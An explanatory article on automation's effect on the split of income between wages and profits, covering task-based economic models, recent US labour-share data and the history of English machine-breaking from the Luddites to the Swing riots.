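# Workers' opposition to AI and automation, and the conflict with shareholders over the gains

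## How automation divides income between workers and owners

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people did before. Over two centuries it has made most people much richer, and for just as long some workers have fought it, from the English machine breakers of 1811 to the South Korean strikes and American ballots of 2026. Automation can raise a company's profits while eliminating some of its workers' jobs or reducing the bargaining power they have from being hard to replace, so workers and shareholders often want different things from it. People also oppose artificial intelligence (AI) for other reasons, and it is unclear how much of the opposition is due to threatened jobs without knowing who stands to lose, and how much.

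The labour share is the part of a firm's or country's income that workers receive as wages and benefits. Capital income is the part that owners receive as profit, dividends, interest and rent. Automation affects wages in two opposing ways. When machines take over tasks, employers need fewer people to do them, which economists call the displacement effect. Automation also makes production cheaper, so output grows and employers need more people for the tasks machines cannot do, which is called the productivity effect. A bank with cash machines needs fewer tellers in each branch, but it may open more branches because each costs less to run. Economists have known that machinery can leave workers worse off since David Ricardo changed his mind on the subject in 1821.

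### The task model

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have built the standard way of thinking about this. They treat production as a list of tasks (welding, painting, inspecting, invoicing), and firms give each task to people or to machines, whichever costs less. In the simplest version every task takes the same slice of total spending, however cheap it becomes. If machines do a share I of the tasks, their owners receive a share I of the income and workers receive the rest, so the labour share is 1 − I and

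wage = (1 − I) × output per worker.

More automation reduces the labour share and raises output per worker. The wage rises only if output per worker grows proportionally more than the labour share shrinks.

How much automation raises output depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the people it replaces. If the number of workers and the stock of machines are fixed, and everyone who loses a task finds work in another, then moving one more percentage point of tasks to machines raises output by roughly ln(c) per cent, where ln is the natural logarithm and c is the cost of doing the task with people divided by the cost of doing it with the machine. The same step cuts the labour share by one percentage point, which is a fall of 1.67% when the labour share is 60%. The average wage rises only if output grows by more than that, which requires c to be above 5.3, so the machine must do the job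 for less than a fifth of what people cost. The firm, however, will buy the machine as soon as it is cheaper at all. Most of the conflict is over automation in the wide range between these two thresholds, where it raises the firm's profits but lowers wages.

### A worked example

In an economy where output per worker is 100 and the labour share is 60%, the wage is 60 and capital income per worker is 40. If automation then cuts the labour share to 50%, whether the wage rises or falls depends entirely on how much output per worker changes.

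| Output per worker | Labour share | Wage | Capital income | Change in wage | Change in capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (before) | 60% | 60 | 40 | | |
| 101 | 50% | 50.5 | 50.5 | −16% | +26% |
| 110 | 50% | 55 | 55 | −8% | +38% |
| 120 | 50% | 60 | 60 | 0 | +50% |
| 130 | 50% | 65 | 65 | +8% | +63% |

Suppose an economy's output is 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners, and automation then reduces the workers' share to half. If output rises to 110, workers lose 5, or about 8% of their income. Owners gain 15, of which 10 is new output and 5 comes from wages. Workers would need a third of the owners' gain to be no worse off. Wages return to their original level if output reaches 120. At 130 both groups gain, but owners gain 25 and workers 5.

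In the row for 101, workers lose 9.5 and owners gain 10.5, so fully compensating the workers would take about nine tenths of the owners' gain. When a machine adds less to output, more of its profit is a transfer from wages, and there is less to bargain over. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation that adds little to output "so-so" automation, and self-service checkouts are the familiar example.

A firm can have a strong incentive to automate even when total output barely grows. In the model, output rises to 101 when machines take over a tenth of all tasks at a cost 10% below that of the people who did them. A single firm with the same opportunity would save about 1% of its total costs, and its accounts would not include the wages its former staff lose. If the firm keeps 5 of every 100 in sales as profit, saving 1% on the other 95 raises its profit by almost a fifth, at least until competitors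 buy the same machine.

Automation can cut workers' pay and also leave the economy worse off, a case Acemoglu and Restrepo examine in a 2024 working paper, *Automation and Rent Dissipation*. Suppose a union has won its members 30 an hour, and the best other job open to them pays 20, which is also what their work there is worth. If a machine does the task for 28, the firm saves 2 an hour and the worker loses 10. The economy is 8 worse off, because it spends 28 on the machine to free labour worth 20, yet the firm has acted sensibly in its own interest. Well-paid workers with strong unions are therefore an attractive target for automation even when the machines are mediocre, and they have more to lose than the average worker in the table.

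Wages can recover in two ways. First, if owners invest their new profits in more capital, output per worker rises even if people and machines keep the same tasks. In the example with an output of 110, the capital stock would have to grow by about 19% to lift output to 120 and the wage back to 60. Second, technology also creates new tasks in which people have the advantage, and this raises the labour share again, as Acemoglu and Restrepo stressed in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). But enough of these tasks may not appear. Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argued in *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023) that developers could build AI to extend what nurses, electricians or teachers can do, but that companies left to themselves would put too much effort into replacing people.

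The speed of automation also matters, since capital takes time to build up. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), a theoretical paper on artificial general intelligence (a machine that could do any task a person can), models how wages depend on the speed of automation relative to saving. When automation is slow compared with saving, speeding it up makes wages grow faster. Past a certain speed, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth because there is too little capital to go with it. At still higher speeds, wages collapse to a fixed floor and stay there, while labour's share of income goes to zero. The same technology can therefore be good or bad for workers depending on whether it takes ten years or fifty to arrive. This gives some support to workers' demands for delay, which economists tend to dismiss.

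### Why shares do not make up for lost wages

A worker who owned enough shares would have no financial reason to object. In the example with an output of 110, capital income rises by 37.5%. To make up for the 5 she loses in wages, a worker would need to have been receiving 13.3 a year from capital before the change, a third of what she would get if capital income were split equally. If savings return 5% a year, she would need savings of about 267, or nearly four and a half years' wages.

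Few workers own nearly that much stock. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) shows that the poorer half of Americans, ranked by wealth, held 1.1% of the total in the first quarter of 2026. The average household in that half therefore owns about one forty-fifth of an equal holding, but would need a third of one to make up for its lost wages. It would lose 5 in wages and get back about 0.33 from its shares.

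Share ownership is concentrated among the richest households. The richest 1% held $28.3 trillion of shares and mutual funds in the third quarter of 2025, up from $23.3 trillion two quarters earlier (Federal Reserve, *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%*, 2026). The next 9% held $20.9 trillion (Federal Reserve, *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, 2026). The richest 0.1% held $13.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, nearly half of the top 1%'s holding, and about the same amount in early 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%*, 2026).

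These figures make people in the middle look somewhat worse off than they are, because the Federal Reserve counts workplace pensions separately and many employees own shares only through those. Capital income also includes rent and interest. But household wealth as a whole is concentrated at the top too. CBS News reported that the top 1% owned 31.7% of American household wealth in the third quarter of 2025, the highest share since records began in 1989 and roughly as much as the bottom 90% combined. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that shares made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, but that average is a poor guide to what a warehouse worker owns.

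Shareholders also have the advantage of being able to spread their risk, even if they aren't rich. An index fund gives anyone with a few hundred dollars a stake in hundreds of firms, so if one fails because it bought the wrong robots, a rival that bought the right ones probably makes up for the loss. With a hundred equal holdings whose fortunes are independent of one another, the typical percentage swing in the value of the whole is a tenth of the swing in a single holding. Real shares move together to some extent, so the protection is weaker than that, but a diversified shareholder can still be quite relaxed about any one company gambling on new machinery.

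A worker has one job, perhaps two, and cannot easily spread the risk of losing it. A crane driver cannot sell a tenth of his future earnings and buy a tenth of a nurse's, and much of what he knows is useless away from cranes. Private insurers do not cover the disappearance of an occupation, because the people most at risk would be the first to sign up and the claims would all come in together. Unemployment benefit typically lasts for months, but the loss of a trade is permanent. The average wage does not show how such losses are distributed. An 8% fall could mean that everyone earns 8% less, or that one worker in twelve loses the whole wage and the rest lose nothing. The second case is likely to produce furious resistance from a small group and indifference from everybody else, including workers who hold the same kind of job in a safer place.

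### The American labour share

The worked example began at 60% because the US labour share was near that level for a long time. It stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), which reports a speech by Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr. *US workers' share of GDP at an all-time low* (McGeever) reported a record low of 53.8% in February 2026. A further low followed in August, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published in September, gives a revised figure of 52.8% for the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Published figures differ slightly. *Labor share of economic growth hits new low* (Scheid, 2026) gave 54.1% as the record in June, which is higher than the February figure and must reflect either a revision or a different series.

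Labour's share is lower when measured as wages and benefits divided by gross domestic income. It was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), which puts 2026 on course to be the first year since 1929 in which employees receive less than half. This measure differs from the Bureau's mainly because it covers the whole economy and counts only employees' pay as labour income, whereas the Bureau leaves out government, non-profit bodies and households, and credits self-employed people with the same hourly pay as employees. Both measures have been falling. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* reports that the whole-economy share fell from 58% in 1980 to 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, while corporate profits rose from 7.2% of income to 11.7%. If income stayed the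 same, a return to the 1980 share would be worth an average of $12,000 a year to each employed American.

American workers have not become poorer over the long run. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts the Bureau of Labor Statistics' labour share at 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000. With the share now at 52.8%, output per hour must have risen by 21% for wages to hold steady. At the Bureau's growth rates, it has risen by about 37% since the end of 2007. Comparisons that start earlier also show workers gaining. McGeever cites the Economic Policy Institute, a research group close to the unions, which found that productivity rose by more than 90% between 1980 and 2025 while hourly pay rose by 33%. Axios, presenting the other side of the argument, reports that median household income was 39% higher in 2024 than in 1984 after inflation. These figures fit the bottom row of the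 table, where workers gain but owners gain far more.

In the year to the second quarter of 2026, output per hour grew by 2.2%, while hourly pay after inflation fell by 0.1%. Profits per unit of output at companies outside finance rose by 17.8%.

The Bureau's tables are a reason for caution about attributing this fall in the labour share to AI, as some people do. Across the business sector, the labour cost of a unit of output rose by 1.4% over that year, while the price of the output rose by 4.7%. When prices rise faster than unit labour costs, the labour share falls whether or not firms have automated any work. The share also dropped by nearly a full point between the first and second quarters, which is too fast for automation to explain, since firms would have had to automate about a fiftieth of the economy's labour in three months. Productivity growth since the end of 2019 has only matched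 its average since 1947, so if automation is nevertheless the main cause, it must be "so-so" automation, which replaces workers but raises productivity little.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the fall in labour's share of income since the pandemic resembles the falls around earlier recessions. One of them, Richard Audoly, told Scheid that the share seems to be coming down "across all industries", whereas one would expect an uneven fall if the cause were a technology that some industries use much more than others. Barr saw "relatively little displacement" so far, Reuters reported, although he thought AI might already be replacing younger and less experienced workers in some sectors. Layoffs that employers blame on AI are a separate question. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) lists several possible causes of the longer decline: technology,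 globalisation, the growing weight of a few dominant firms, weaker unions and demographic change. Several of these reinforce one another. For example, a union is weaker when a factory can move abroad or credibly threaten to buy robots. Nobody has a convincing way to measure how much each cause contributed, and a falling labour share is not by itself evidence of automation.

### Would a lower labour share raise wages?

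Autor and Kausik mainly argue that workers in rich countries would earn more if their share of income were smaller. Autor, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has spent much of his career studying how machines affect jobs and co-wrote the 2023 plea for AI that helps workers, so it is hard to dismiss the paper as a lobbyist's work.

Autor and Kausik start from the equation above, in which the wage equals the labour share times output per worker. In a workshop with one person and ten good machines, where custom requires the person to do nearly every step by hand, she receives almost all the income, but that income is small because the machines stand idle. If the machines take over some of the steps, her share falls but her wage rises. If they take over every step, her wage is zero. The labour share that gives the highest wage lies somewhere in between. Autor and Kausik prove that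 in a competitive economy where doubling both labour and capital doubles output, this share depends only on the amount of capital per worker. In the simplest form of the production function they use, the share is lower when there is more capital per worker.

The proof is valid, but it doesn't show which side of the maximum a real country is on. To find out, the paper uses data from the United States for 1954 to 2019, and from Japan and ten European countries for 1995 to about 2021. It fits a standard production function and concludes that the labour share is too high in all twelve countries. For the United States, it estimates that a 1% fall in the labour share (from 60% to 59.4%, say) raises the average wage by 2.4%, and that the falling share accounts for about 16% of American wage growth over those 65 years. In the other eleven countries the share rose slightly, and the paper estimates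 that this held wages back.

Under that estimate, if the labour share in the worked example falls from 60% to 50%, output per worker has to rise from 100 to about 186, and the wage from 60 to 93. Output of 120 would be enough to keep the wage at 60, so the estimate implies an enormous productivity effect. In the task model, machines would have to do the work for about one three-hundredth of what people cost. Some software may come close to that, but dock cranes and factory robots do not.

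The estimate does not fit recent history either. By the same arithmetic, a fall in the labour share from 63.9% to 52.8% should have raised American output per hour by about 91% since 2000, before counting any other source of growth. Even at its long-run average of 2.1% a year, output per hour would have grown by only 73% over that time from all causes. This is a rough check, because Autor and Kausik use a different measure of the labour share and their data stop in 2019. Still, either the estimate is much too high or much of the fall had causes other than productive machines. The second possibility is not reassuring for workers, because Autor and Kausik say their result does not hold where the labour share falls because firms have gained market power, and in that case they expect wages to fall.

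The trouble seems to lie in the formula. Leaving aside a correction for how easily capital replaces labour, Autor and Kausik calculate the percentage change in the wage for each 1% rise in the labour share as

1 − (labour share × ln k),

where k is capital per hour worked. With a labour share of 0.6 and $250 of capital for each hour, ln k is 5.5 and the result is −2.3, close to the published American figure. Now count the same capital in thousands of dollars. k becomes 0.25, its logarithm is −1.4, and the result is +1.8, so that a lower labour share now *reduces* wages. Nothing in the economy has changed except the unit. The correction term does not cure this, because the underlying production function has the same defect: it compares a number of dollars with a number of hours as if they were the same sort of thing. Autor and Kausik convert yen, kronor and pounds into euros before they compare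 countries. Had they left the Japanese figures in yen, the simple formula would have given Japan a far larger effect.

This also means that the agreement among twelve countries is weaker evidence than it sounds. The effect has the same sign everywhere mainly because capital per hour, measured in dollars or euros, is a large number in every country. The small standard error on the American estimate (0.04) covers only the uncertainty about how easily capital replaces labour, and eleven of the countries share a single pooled estimate of that. The calculation needs to replace ln k with the cost of the machine relative to the worker in the tasks that firms actually automate, but national totals of capital and hours do not include that relative cost.

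Wages can rise while labour's share of income falls, as has happened in the United States since 1980. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models the effects of AI in an ageing population. In the model, AI lowers the labour share if it is a fairly good substitute for workers, but lowers wages only if it is a very close one. The paper puts the realistic values between these two points, where wages rise and the labour share falls. If that is right, the average worker has more reason to object to how the gains are divided than to AI itself. Workers whose own tasks are automated may still lose out even if the average wage rises.

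Autor and Kausik accept that a lower labour share can cut pay in some sectors even as average pay rises, and that it must widen inequality as long as so few people own most of the capital. They compare the danger to that in mineral-rich countries, where a small group often controls both the income and the state. Their counterexample is Norway, which puts its oil profits into a public fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens.

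## English machine breakers, 1811 to 1832

English textile workers in 1811 owned no shares in the firms that employed them. Few could vote, and the law forbade them to bargain together over pay. When employers brought in new machinery, or put old machinery to new uses, some workers broke it at night and sent threatening letters signed "Ned Ludd". According to the story, Ludd was an apprentice who had smashed his knitting machine with a hammer. The workers, known as Luddites, came from three trades in different parts of the country and had different complaints.

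### Stockings, woollen cloth and cotton

The first Luddites were framework knitters, who made stockings in the villages around Nottingham. Most of them rented their knitting frames and worked for hosiers, merchants who paid them by the piece. *'Engines of Mischief'* (Randall, 2006) traces the unrest to falling piece rates, to speculators who had brought more workers into the trade by buying frames to rent out, and to "wide frames". A wide frame produced a flat sheet of fabric, which hosiers cut up and sewed into cheap stockings. The work took less skill, so women and apprentices could do it after little training. The knitters thought the product shoddy and believed that a charter from Charles II allowed them to destroy any frame that made it.

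At first the knitters only removed a part from each frame they objected to, so that it would not run. On 11 March 1811 a crowd in the village of Arnold broke 50 frames, and about two weeks later the Nottingham hosiers publicly recommended a return to the old prices. The truce lasted through the summer. In the autumn trade got worse, hosiers used more wide frames, and the knitters began breaking them again, nearly a hundred in one week that winter. They chose their targets with some care, and in one hosier's house at Bulwell they smashed every wide frame but left the standard ones alone. Several firms raised their rates, and the knitters published a list of them, which implied that those firms' frames were now safe. But nobody could make the rest of the trade follow, and hosiers who paid the full price had to compete with those who did not.

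In Yorkshire the shearing frame threatened to eliminate the trade of the croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears. From February 1812 armed parties with blackened faces smashed the frames in small workshops near Huddersfield. One owner, James Brook, had already dismantled his frame out of fear, but the croppers broke it anyway and left his hand shears undamaged. Many small masters had bought shearing frames reluctantly, because they could not match the prices of the big mills. By April most of them had given the frames up, but the big mills had not. On 12 April the croppers attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, where soldiers were waiting behind stone breastworks, and two of the attackers died. Later that month Luddites shot dead another mill owner, William Horsfall. As Randall points out, frightening the small firms achieved little while the large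 ones kept their machines and went on undercutting them.

Attackers in Lancashire and Cheshire targeted power looms, which wove cotton by steam and threatened the handloom weavers who worked at home. Crowds of up to 3,000 people attacked mills in daylight, in the same weeks as riots over the price of food. After two attacks, one firm at Middleton announced that it would stop using its looms. On 24 April rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton with about 170 looms inside, a loss of over £6,000.

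### Petitions, soldiers and the death penalty

The croppers first appealed to Parliament, arguing at inquiries in 1803 and 1806 for keeping old statutes that restricted finishing machinery in the woollen trade. Parliament repealed the statutes in 1809. The cotton weavers organised a petition and a strike in 1808. The framework knitters turned to Parliament in earnest only in the spring of 1812, after months of frame-breaking. They took only days to collect more than 10,000 signatures for a bill to regulate their trade.

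The House of Lords rejected the bill in a single afternoon in July. Luddite Bicentenary's *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords* (2012) reprints the debate, in which no peer defended the bill or offered the knitters anything in its place. The Earl of Lauderdale argued that a minimum wage would lead masters to discharge their men whenever work was slack, a point economists still debate. He also called it monstrous to ban a cheap article that people at home and abroad wanted to buy. The prime minister, Lord Liverpool, said that commerce did best when legislators meddled least, and that Britain owed its commercial superiority to machinery.

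Parliament had moved much faster on punishment. An Act of 1788 already allowed judges to transport frame-breakers to a penal colony for up to fourteen years, and in February 1812 the government proposed to hang them instead. In Hansard's *Frame Work Bill*, the record of the Commons debate, several members objected that no court had yet convicted anyone under the existing law because witnesses would not come forward, and that witnesses would be even less willing if their evidence could hang a neighbour. Sir Samuel Romilly, a campaigner against capital punishment, added that no member could honestly claim to know whether the men were angry at their masters or at the machines. A supporter of the bill replied that peace was worth "the forfeiture of a few lives". The bill became law in March, and Parliament went back to transportation at the end of 1813.

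Randall thinks the Act was useless for prosecuting people but did frighten them. Soldiers probably mattered more than the Act. He cites an estimate of about 35,000 available troops, including local militia, and describes night patrols, spies, mass arrests and the probable torture of suspects. Machine-breaking had largely stopped by the end of April 1812, and the movement was finished after the mass hangings of January 1813.

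### Whether the Luddites opposed machines

Randall considers it unjust that "Luddite" now means someone with an unthinking hatred of technology, although he also says that resistance to labour-saving technology was the one thing the three movements had in common. The evidence from Nottingham supports his defence of them. Knitters had used wide frames to make pantaloons for years without objection. In December 1811 a local newspaper explained that the men were breaking frames "not for being upon any new construction" but because hosiers used them to make worthless goods. The knitters also smashed some ordinary frames whose owners had cut the rates, and a few that women operated. Their dispute was about pay, the rules of the trade and who might work in it. Breaking frames was a convenient way to apply pressure, since the frames were valuable and stood unguarded in cottages.

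This account fits the north much less well. The croppers broke shearing frames whatever the owner paid. The Lancashire weavers had already failed to negotiate limits on the use of steam looms, and informers reported that they were determined to "do away with those steam looms". Historians disagree about the Luddites' attitude to machinery partly because they focus on different counties.

Historians also disagree about how political the movement was. E. P. Thompson, whose history of the English working class improved the Luddites' reputation, thought they were always close to revolution. Malcolm Thomis thought they broke machines as a deliberate policy and had little to do with radicals. John Dinwiddy found that trade grievances and politics became mixed in the north in the later stages, but not around Nottingham. Not everyone involved can have been defending their own job. Neither of the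 men who died after the attack at Rawfolds worked in the woollen trade, and the dead at Middleton included two miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier. Bread was expensive, trade with America had collapsed, and whole communities sided with the workers whose incomes were at risk.

In 2015 the economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues argued that writers had greatly exaggerated the fear of replacement by machines, both in the Luddite riots and in the farm riots of 1830. Caprettini and Voth (2018) quote this view and reject it for 1830 in *Rage against the machines*, a brief for policymakers. The riots that year were numerous enough to test the claim statistically.

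### Captain Swing and the threshing machine

Before farms had machines, labourers spent the winter in barns threshing grain with flails, which could provide as much as half of their income for the season. A horse-powered threshing machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and a water-powered one about tenfold. The machines spread quickly after 1810. In August 1830 riots broke out in Kent, and over the next two years they reached 45 counties, with about 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on officials. Threatening letters bore the name of "Captain Swing", an invented figure like Ned Ludd. In the second half of 1830 alone, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines. The army put down the rising and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though only a small fraction were carried out.

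*Rage against the Machines* (2020), by the economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth, uses newspaper advertisements to locate threshing machines, which nobody counted at the time. Advertisements for farms for sale or to let usually listed the farm's equipment. The economists searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 and found 549 advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, including some in which makers listed their customers. They added machines described in official farming surveys, then compared 9,674 parishes. There was a riot in 26.1% of the parishes where they had found a machine, compared with 13.6% of the rest.

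That comparison alone does not show that machines caused riots, because farmers chose where to put them. A farmer who expected trouble might have kept workers threshing by hand, which would hide some of the effect. Some other factor might also have led a parish to have both more machines and more riots. The ideal experiment would have distributed threshing machines by lottery. Without one, economists look for an instrument, something that made machines more likely in some places than in others but could not have influenced riots in any other way.

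Caprettini and Voth use clay. Heavy clay soil in Britain tends to hold water and was hard to work for wheat, and wheat was the only grain that the early machines could thresh at a profit. A parish on heavy soil therefore had less use for a machine, for a reason that had nothing to do with the temper of its labourers. Other things equal, a parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than a parish with none, and 0.218 fewer riots. If the soil affected riots only through the machines, then each machine must account for

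0.218 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots.

A second version, which compares parishes only within the same broad region, gives 6.6. The simple correlation, which doesn't use the clay, is far smaller, at 0.35 to 0.39 extra riots for each recorded machine. That is still more than the average of 0.31 riots per parish.

The method assumes that clay had no other influence on riots, and nobody can prove this. Caprettini and Voth show that heavy soil was unrelated to population density, spending on poor relief, or the share of people who worked on farms. It was also unrelated to unrest before 1830, but they found fewer than 700 earlier incidents in seven decades, so this is not a very demanding test.

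The estimate of 6.4 riots per machine is hard to take literally. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, which would imply 0.40 riots per parish, more than took place. Missing records explain why the number per machine is so high, but not why the total is too large. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, only 36 of which had advertised one, so each recorded machine represents several others. The total may be too large because the margin of error is wide (roughly 3 to 10 riots per machine). At the bottom of that range, the machines account for about two thirds of the riots. Wheat parishes may also have differed in some other way that made riots more likely. By the simple correlation, recorded machines account for only 7 or 8% of the riots, which must be too low because so many machines are missing from the records. Threshing machines were clearly an important cause of the riots,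 but the evidence is consistent with a wide range of estimates of their share.

The effect depended on whether labourers had other ways to make a living. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes in half by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres, at about 74 kilometres. A machine was associated with only a third as many extra riots in the nearer half as in the farther half, presumably because people could leave for the towns. They also divided the parishes by enclosure, the conversion of common land into private fields. Labourers had often kept a cow or a few sheep on the commons, and those who lost this land had little but wages to live on. The link between machines and riots was markedly stronger where landowners had enclosed more land. Both results are simple correlations, because the clay method is too imprecise once the sample is cut in half, and Caprettini and Voth call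 them suggestive. They are consistent with people rioting over lost income rather than over machinery as such.

The Swing riots may have held back mechanisation, but the 2020 article should not be cited for that claim. *Rage Against the Machines*, the 2017 working-paper version by Caprettini and Voth, reported that farmers in areas with riots adopted new technology more slowly for decades afterwards, and that patenting slowed there too. The 2018 brief repeats this and adds that more generous poor relief weakened the link between machines and unrest. Neither result appears in the main text of the published article, which does not cover what happened after the riots. The brief also used a different instrument, which combined the land's suitability for wheat with the availability of water power.

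### The handloom weavers

Handloom weavers did worse than any other large group of workers in this period, although an earlier wave of machinery had made them prosperous. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century and about 300 hours by 1795. Spinners rioted in 1779, but cheap yarn increased the demand for weavers, and many former spinners took up weaving at home because it was easy to learn and paid better. This is a strong example of the productivity effect, in which machines take over one task and employers need far more people for the next. The weavers' trouble began when weaving was mechanized too.

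*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) compiles the surviving wage figures. A handloom weaver earned 240 old pence (£1) a week in 1806, 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. Cotton factory workers earned about 120 pence a week from 1806 to 1820. After allowing for prices, weavers' pay more than halved between 1806 and 1820, and fell to about a quarter of its level in the good years before 1800. A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a week's earnings bought 281 pounds of food around 1800, averaged across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, and 103 pounds in 1818–1825.

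| Year | Handloom weavers | Cotton factory workers | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 | very few |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 107,000 | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 | 14,150 |
| 1833 | 213,000 | 208,000 | at least 100,000 |

Meanwhile the cotton industry grew from about 1% of the British economy in the early 1780s to 7 or 8% in 1811–1813. Annual imports of raw cotton rose from 26 million lb in the early 1790s to 300 million lb in the early 1830s, and by 1815 cotton goods made up 42% of British exports. Its workers gained little from this growth. Multiplying wages by numbers employed gives a weekly wage bill of about £229,000 in 1806 and £164,000 in 1820, a fall of 28% while the number of workers rose by a third.

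No complete series of profits exists, so it is uncertain how much of the difference went to the mill owners. Acemoglu and Johnson rely on the historian Eric Hobsbawm for the view that many employers did very well. Richard Arkwright, for example, became enormously rich from spinning, though Samuel Crompton, who invented a better machine, died poor. Competition also forced down the price of cloth, so part of the gain went to customers, many of them abroad.

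The table suggests that the power loom was only part of the reason handloom weavers' wages fell. About 85% of the fall in their money wages between 1806 and 1830 had happened by 1820, when there were 14,150 power looms and 240,000 handloom weavers. Early power looms were hardly faster than handlooms. Even if each one had already done the work of seven and a half handlooms, as it did by the mid-1820s, power looms would have produced less than a third of the cloth. The number of weavers had also grown by 30% since 1806, in a trade that anyone could enter, and war had disrupted their markets. A few cheap producers can pull down the price for everybody, so power looms may have affected wages more than their numbers suggest. But it seems that overcrowding caused much of the early fall, and that the power loom then made recovery impossible.

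The handloom weavers stayed in their trade even though a factory job paid about a quarter more by 1820. Some were unwilling to give up working at home, at their own pace and with their families, for a supervised shift in a mill. Thompson made this loss of independence central to his history. There were also few other jobs. Power-loom factories employed only about 11,000 people in 1820, and mill owners preferred women and children, who cost less and were easier to control. Other industries were not growing fast enough to take in a couple of hundred thousand weavers.

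### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo was the leading economist of his day and a rich member of Parliament. In 1819 he told the Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He assumed that an employer who saved on labour in one trade would use the same capital to hire people in another. Two years later he withdrew this opinion in *On Machinery*, a chapter he added to the third edition of his *Principles*. He now held that replacing workers with machines is "often very injurious" to them, and he gave an example to show how.

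An employer has capital of £20,000. Of this, £7,000 is in buildings and tools, and £13,000 is a stock of food and other necessaries with which he pays his workers for the year. They produce £15,000 of necessaries. He puts £13,000 back into the stock for next year's wages and keeps £2,000, a profit of 10%. One year he has half the workers build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 of necessaries. His capital and profit are unchanged, but after he takes his £2,000 out of the £7,500, he has only £5,500 left to pay wages.

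| | Before | While workers build the machine | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Employer's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

From then on the machine and the remaining workers produce £7,500 a year, just enough to replace the £5,500 and yield the usual profit. The fund that pays wages has shrunk by 58%, and most of the workers have lost their jobs. The workers' share of the product has fallen from 87% to 73%, and the product itself has halved. The employer has no reason to mind, because his profit is unchanged. Ricardo kept the profit equal to simplify the example. If the machine raised it by even a few pounds, the employer would have reason to build it.

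Ricardo concluded that workers who thought machinery bad for them were right in their economics, not suffering from "prejudice and error". In his second case, total output need not fall. A farmer with a hundred men finds that he can get a larger crop by using the food of fifty of them to keep horses, but the fifty men are still out of work. Farmers who bought horse-driven threshing machines did something very similar.

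Ricardo did not want to stop the use of machinery. In his example, all the harm comes from moving workers from food production to building a machine that is introduced suddenly. He admitted that real inventions arrive gradually and that employers mostly pay for them out of new savings, so the demand for labour would usually keep growing, though more slowly than capital. Cheaper goods would also let employers save more and eventually hire more people. He argued that if the state discouraged machinery, owners would take their capital abroad, where it would employ no English workers. Employers still make this argument, which is strong wherever capital can move but workers cannot.

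Acemoglu and Johnson believe that the weavers changed Ricardo's mind. The economist John Barton had put much the same theoretical argument to him in 1817, and Ricardo had rejected it. Ricardo then entered Parliament and sat on a committee on poor relief while weavers were petitioning and demonstrating, and by 1821 he had accepted the argument. The timing suggests a link, but Acemoglu and Johnson concede that nobody has found exactly when he changed his mind. Ricardo does not mention the weavers in the chapter. He says he had reasoned wrongly in assuming that a country's total product must rise whenever its profits and rents do. He may simply have taken four years to accept Barton's argument.

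### How long wages took to rise

The usual reply is that machinery made British workers much better off. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that wages eventually rose, but argue that this does not happen automatically. In their account, railways and heavy industry first had to create new kinds of work, which happened on a large scale only after about 1850, and workers had to gain the votes and legal unions they needed to claim a share. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* lists some of the early political changes: seats in Parliament for Manchester and other industrial towns in 1832, factory inspection and limits on child labour in 1833, and the repeal in the 1840s of the tariffs that had kept bread expensive.

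Economic historians have argued for decades about when real wages (wages adjusted for prices) began to rise. In 1983 Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. In 1998 Charles Feinstein found that they rose by only 12% between 1780 and 1840. For 1815 to 1851, Feinstein's figures show a rise of 21%, Robert Allen's 25% and Gregory Clark's 51%. Even Clark's figure amounts to little more than 1% a year, and Allen's to 0.6%.

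The three series use nearly the same money wages but different estimates of the cost of living. For a while the main dispute was over how much working families spent on bread and flour. Feinstein put the share at about 30% of their spending. Clark at first used 18.5%, based partly on a political pamphlet from 1734. He later raised his figure to about Feinstein's level, but his series still shows prices falling faster after 1820, and so real wages rising faster. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's prices, which suit their argument better, though they give reasons and report the alternatives. All three series show that real wages were stagnant until 1815, and there is wide agreement that they grew steadily from the mid or late 1830s.

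Machines cannot have caused all of the stagnation. By then, factory machinery had displaced craftsmen on a large scale only in cotton, which was less than a tenth of the economy. Mokyr points to war, bad harvests and unprecedented population growth. But the wage figures do show that the gains from machinery were too small, or too narrowly shared, to offset these pressures until the 1830s at the earliest.

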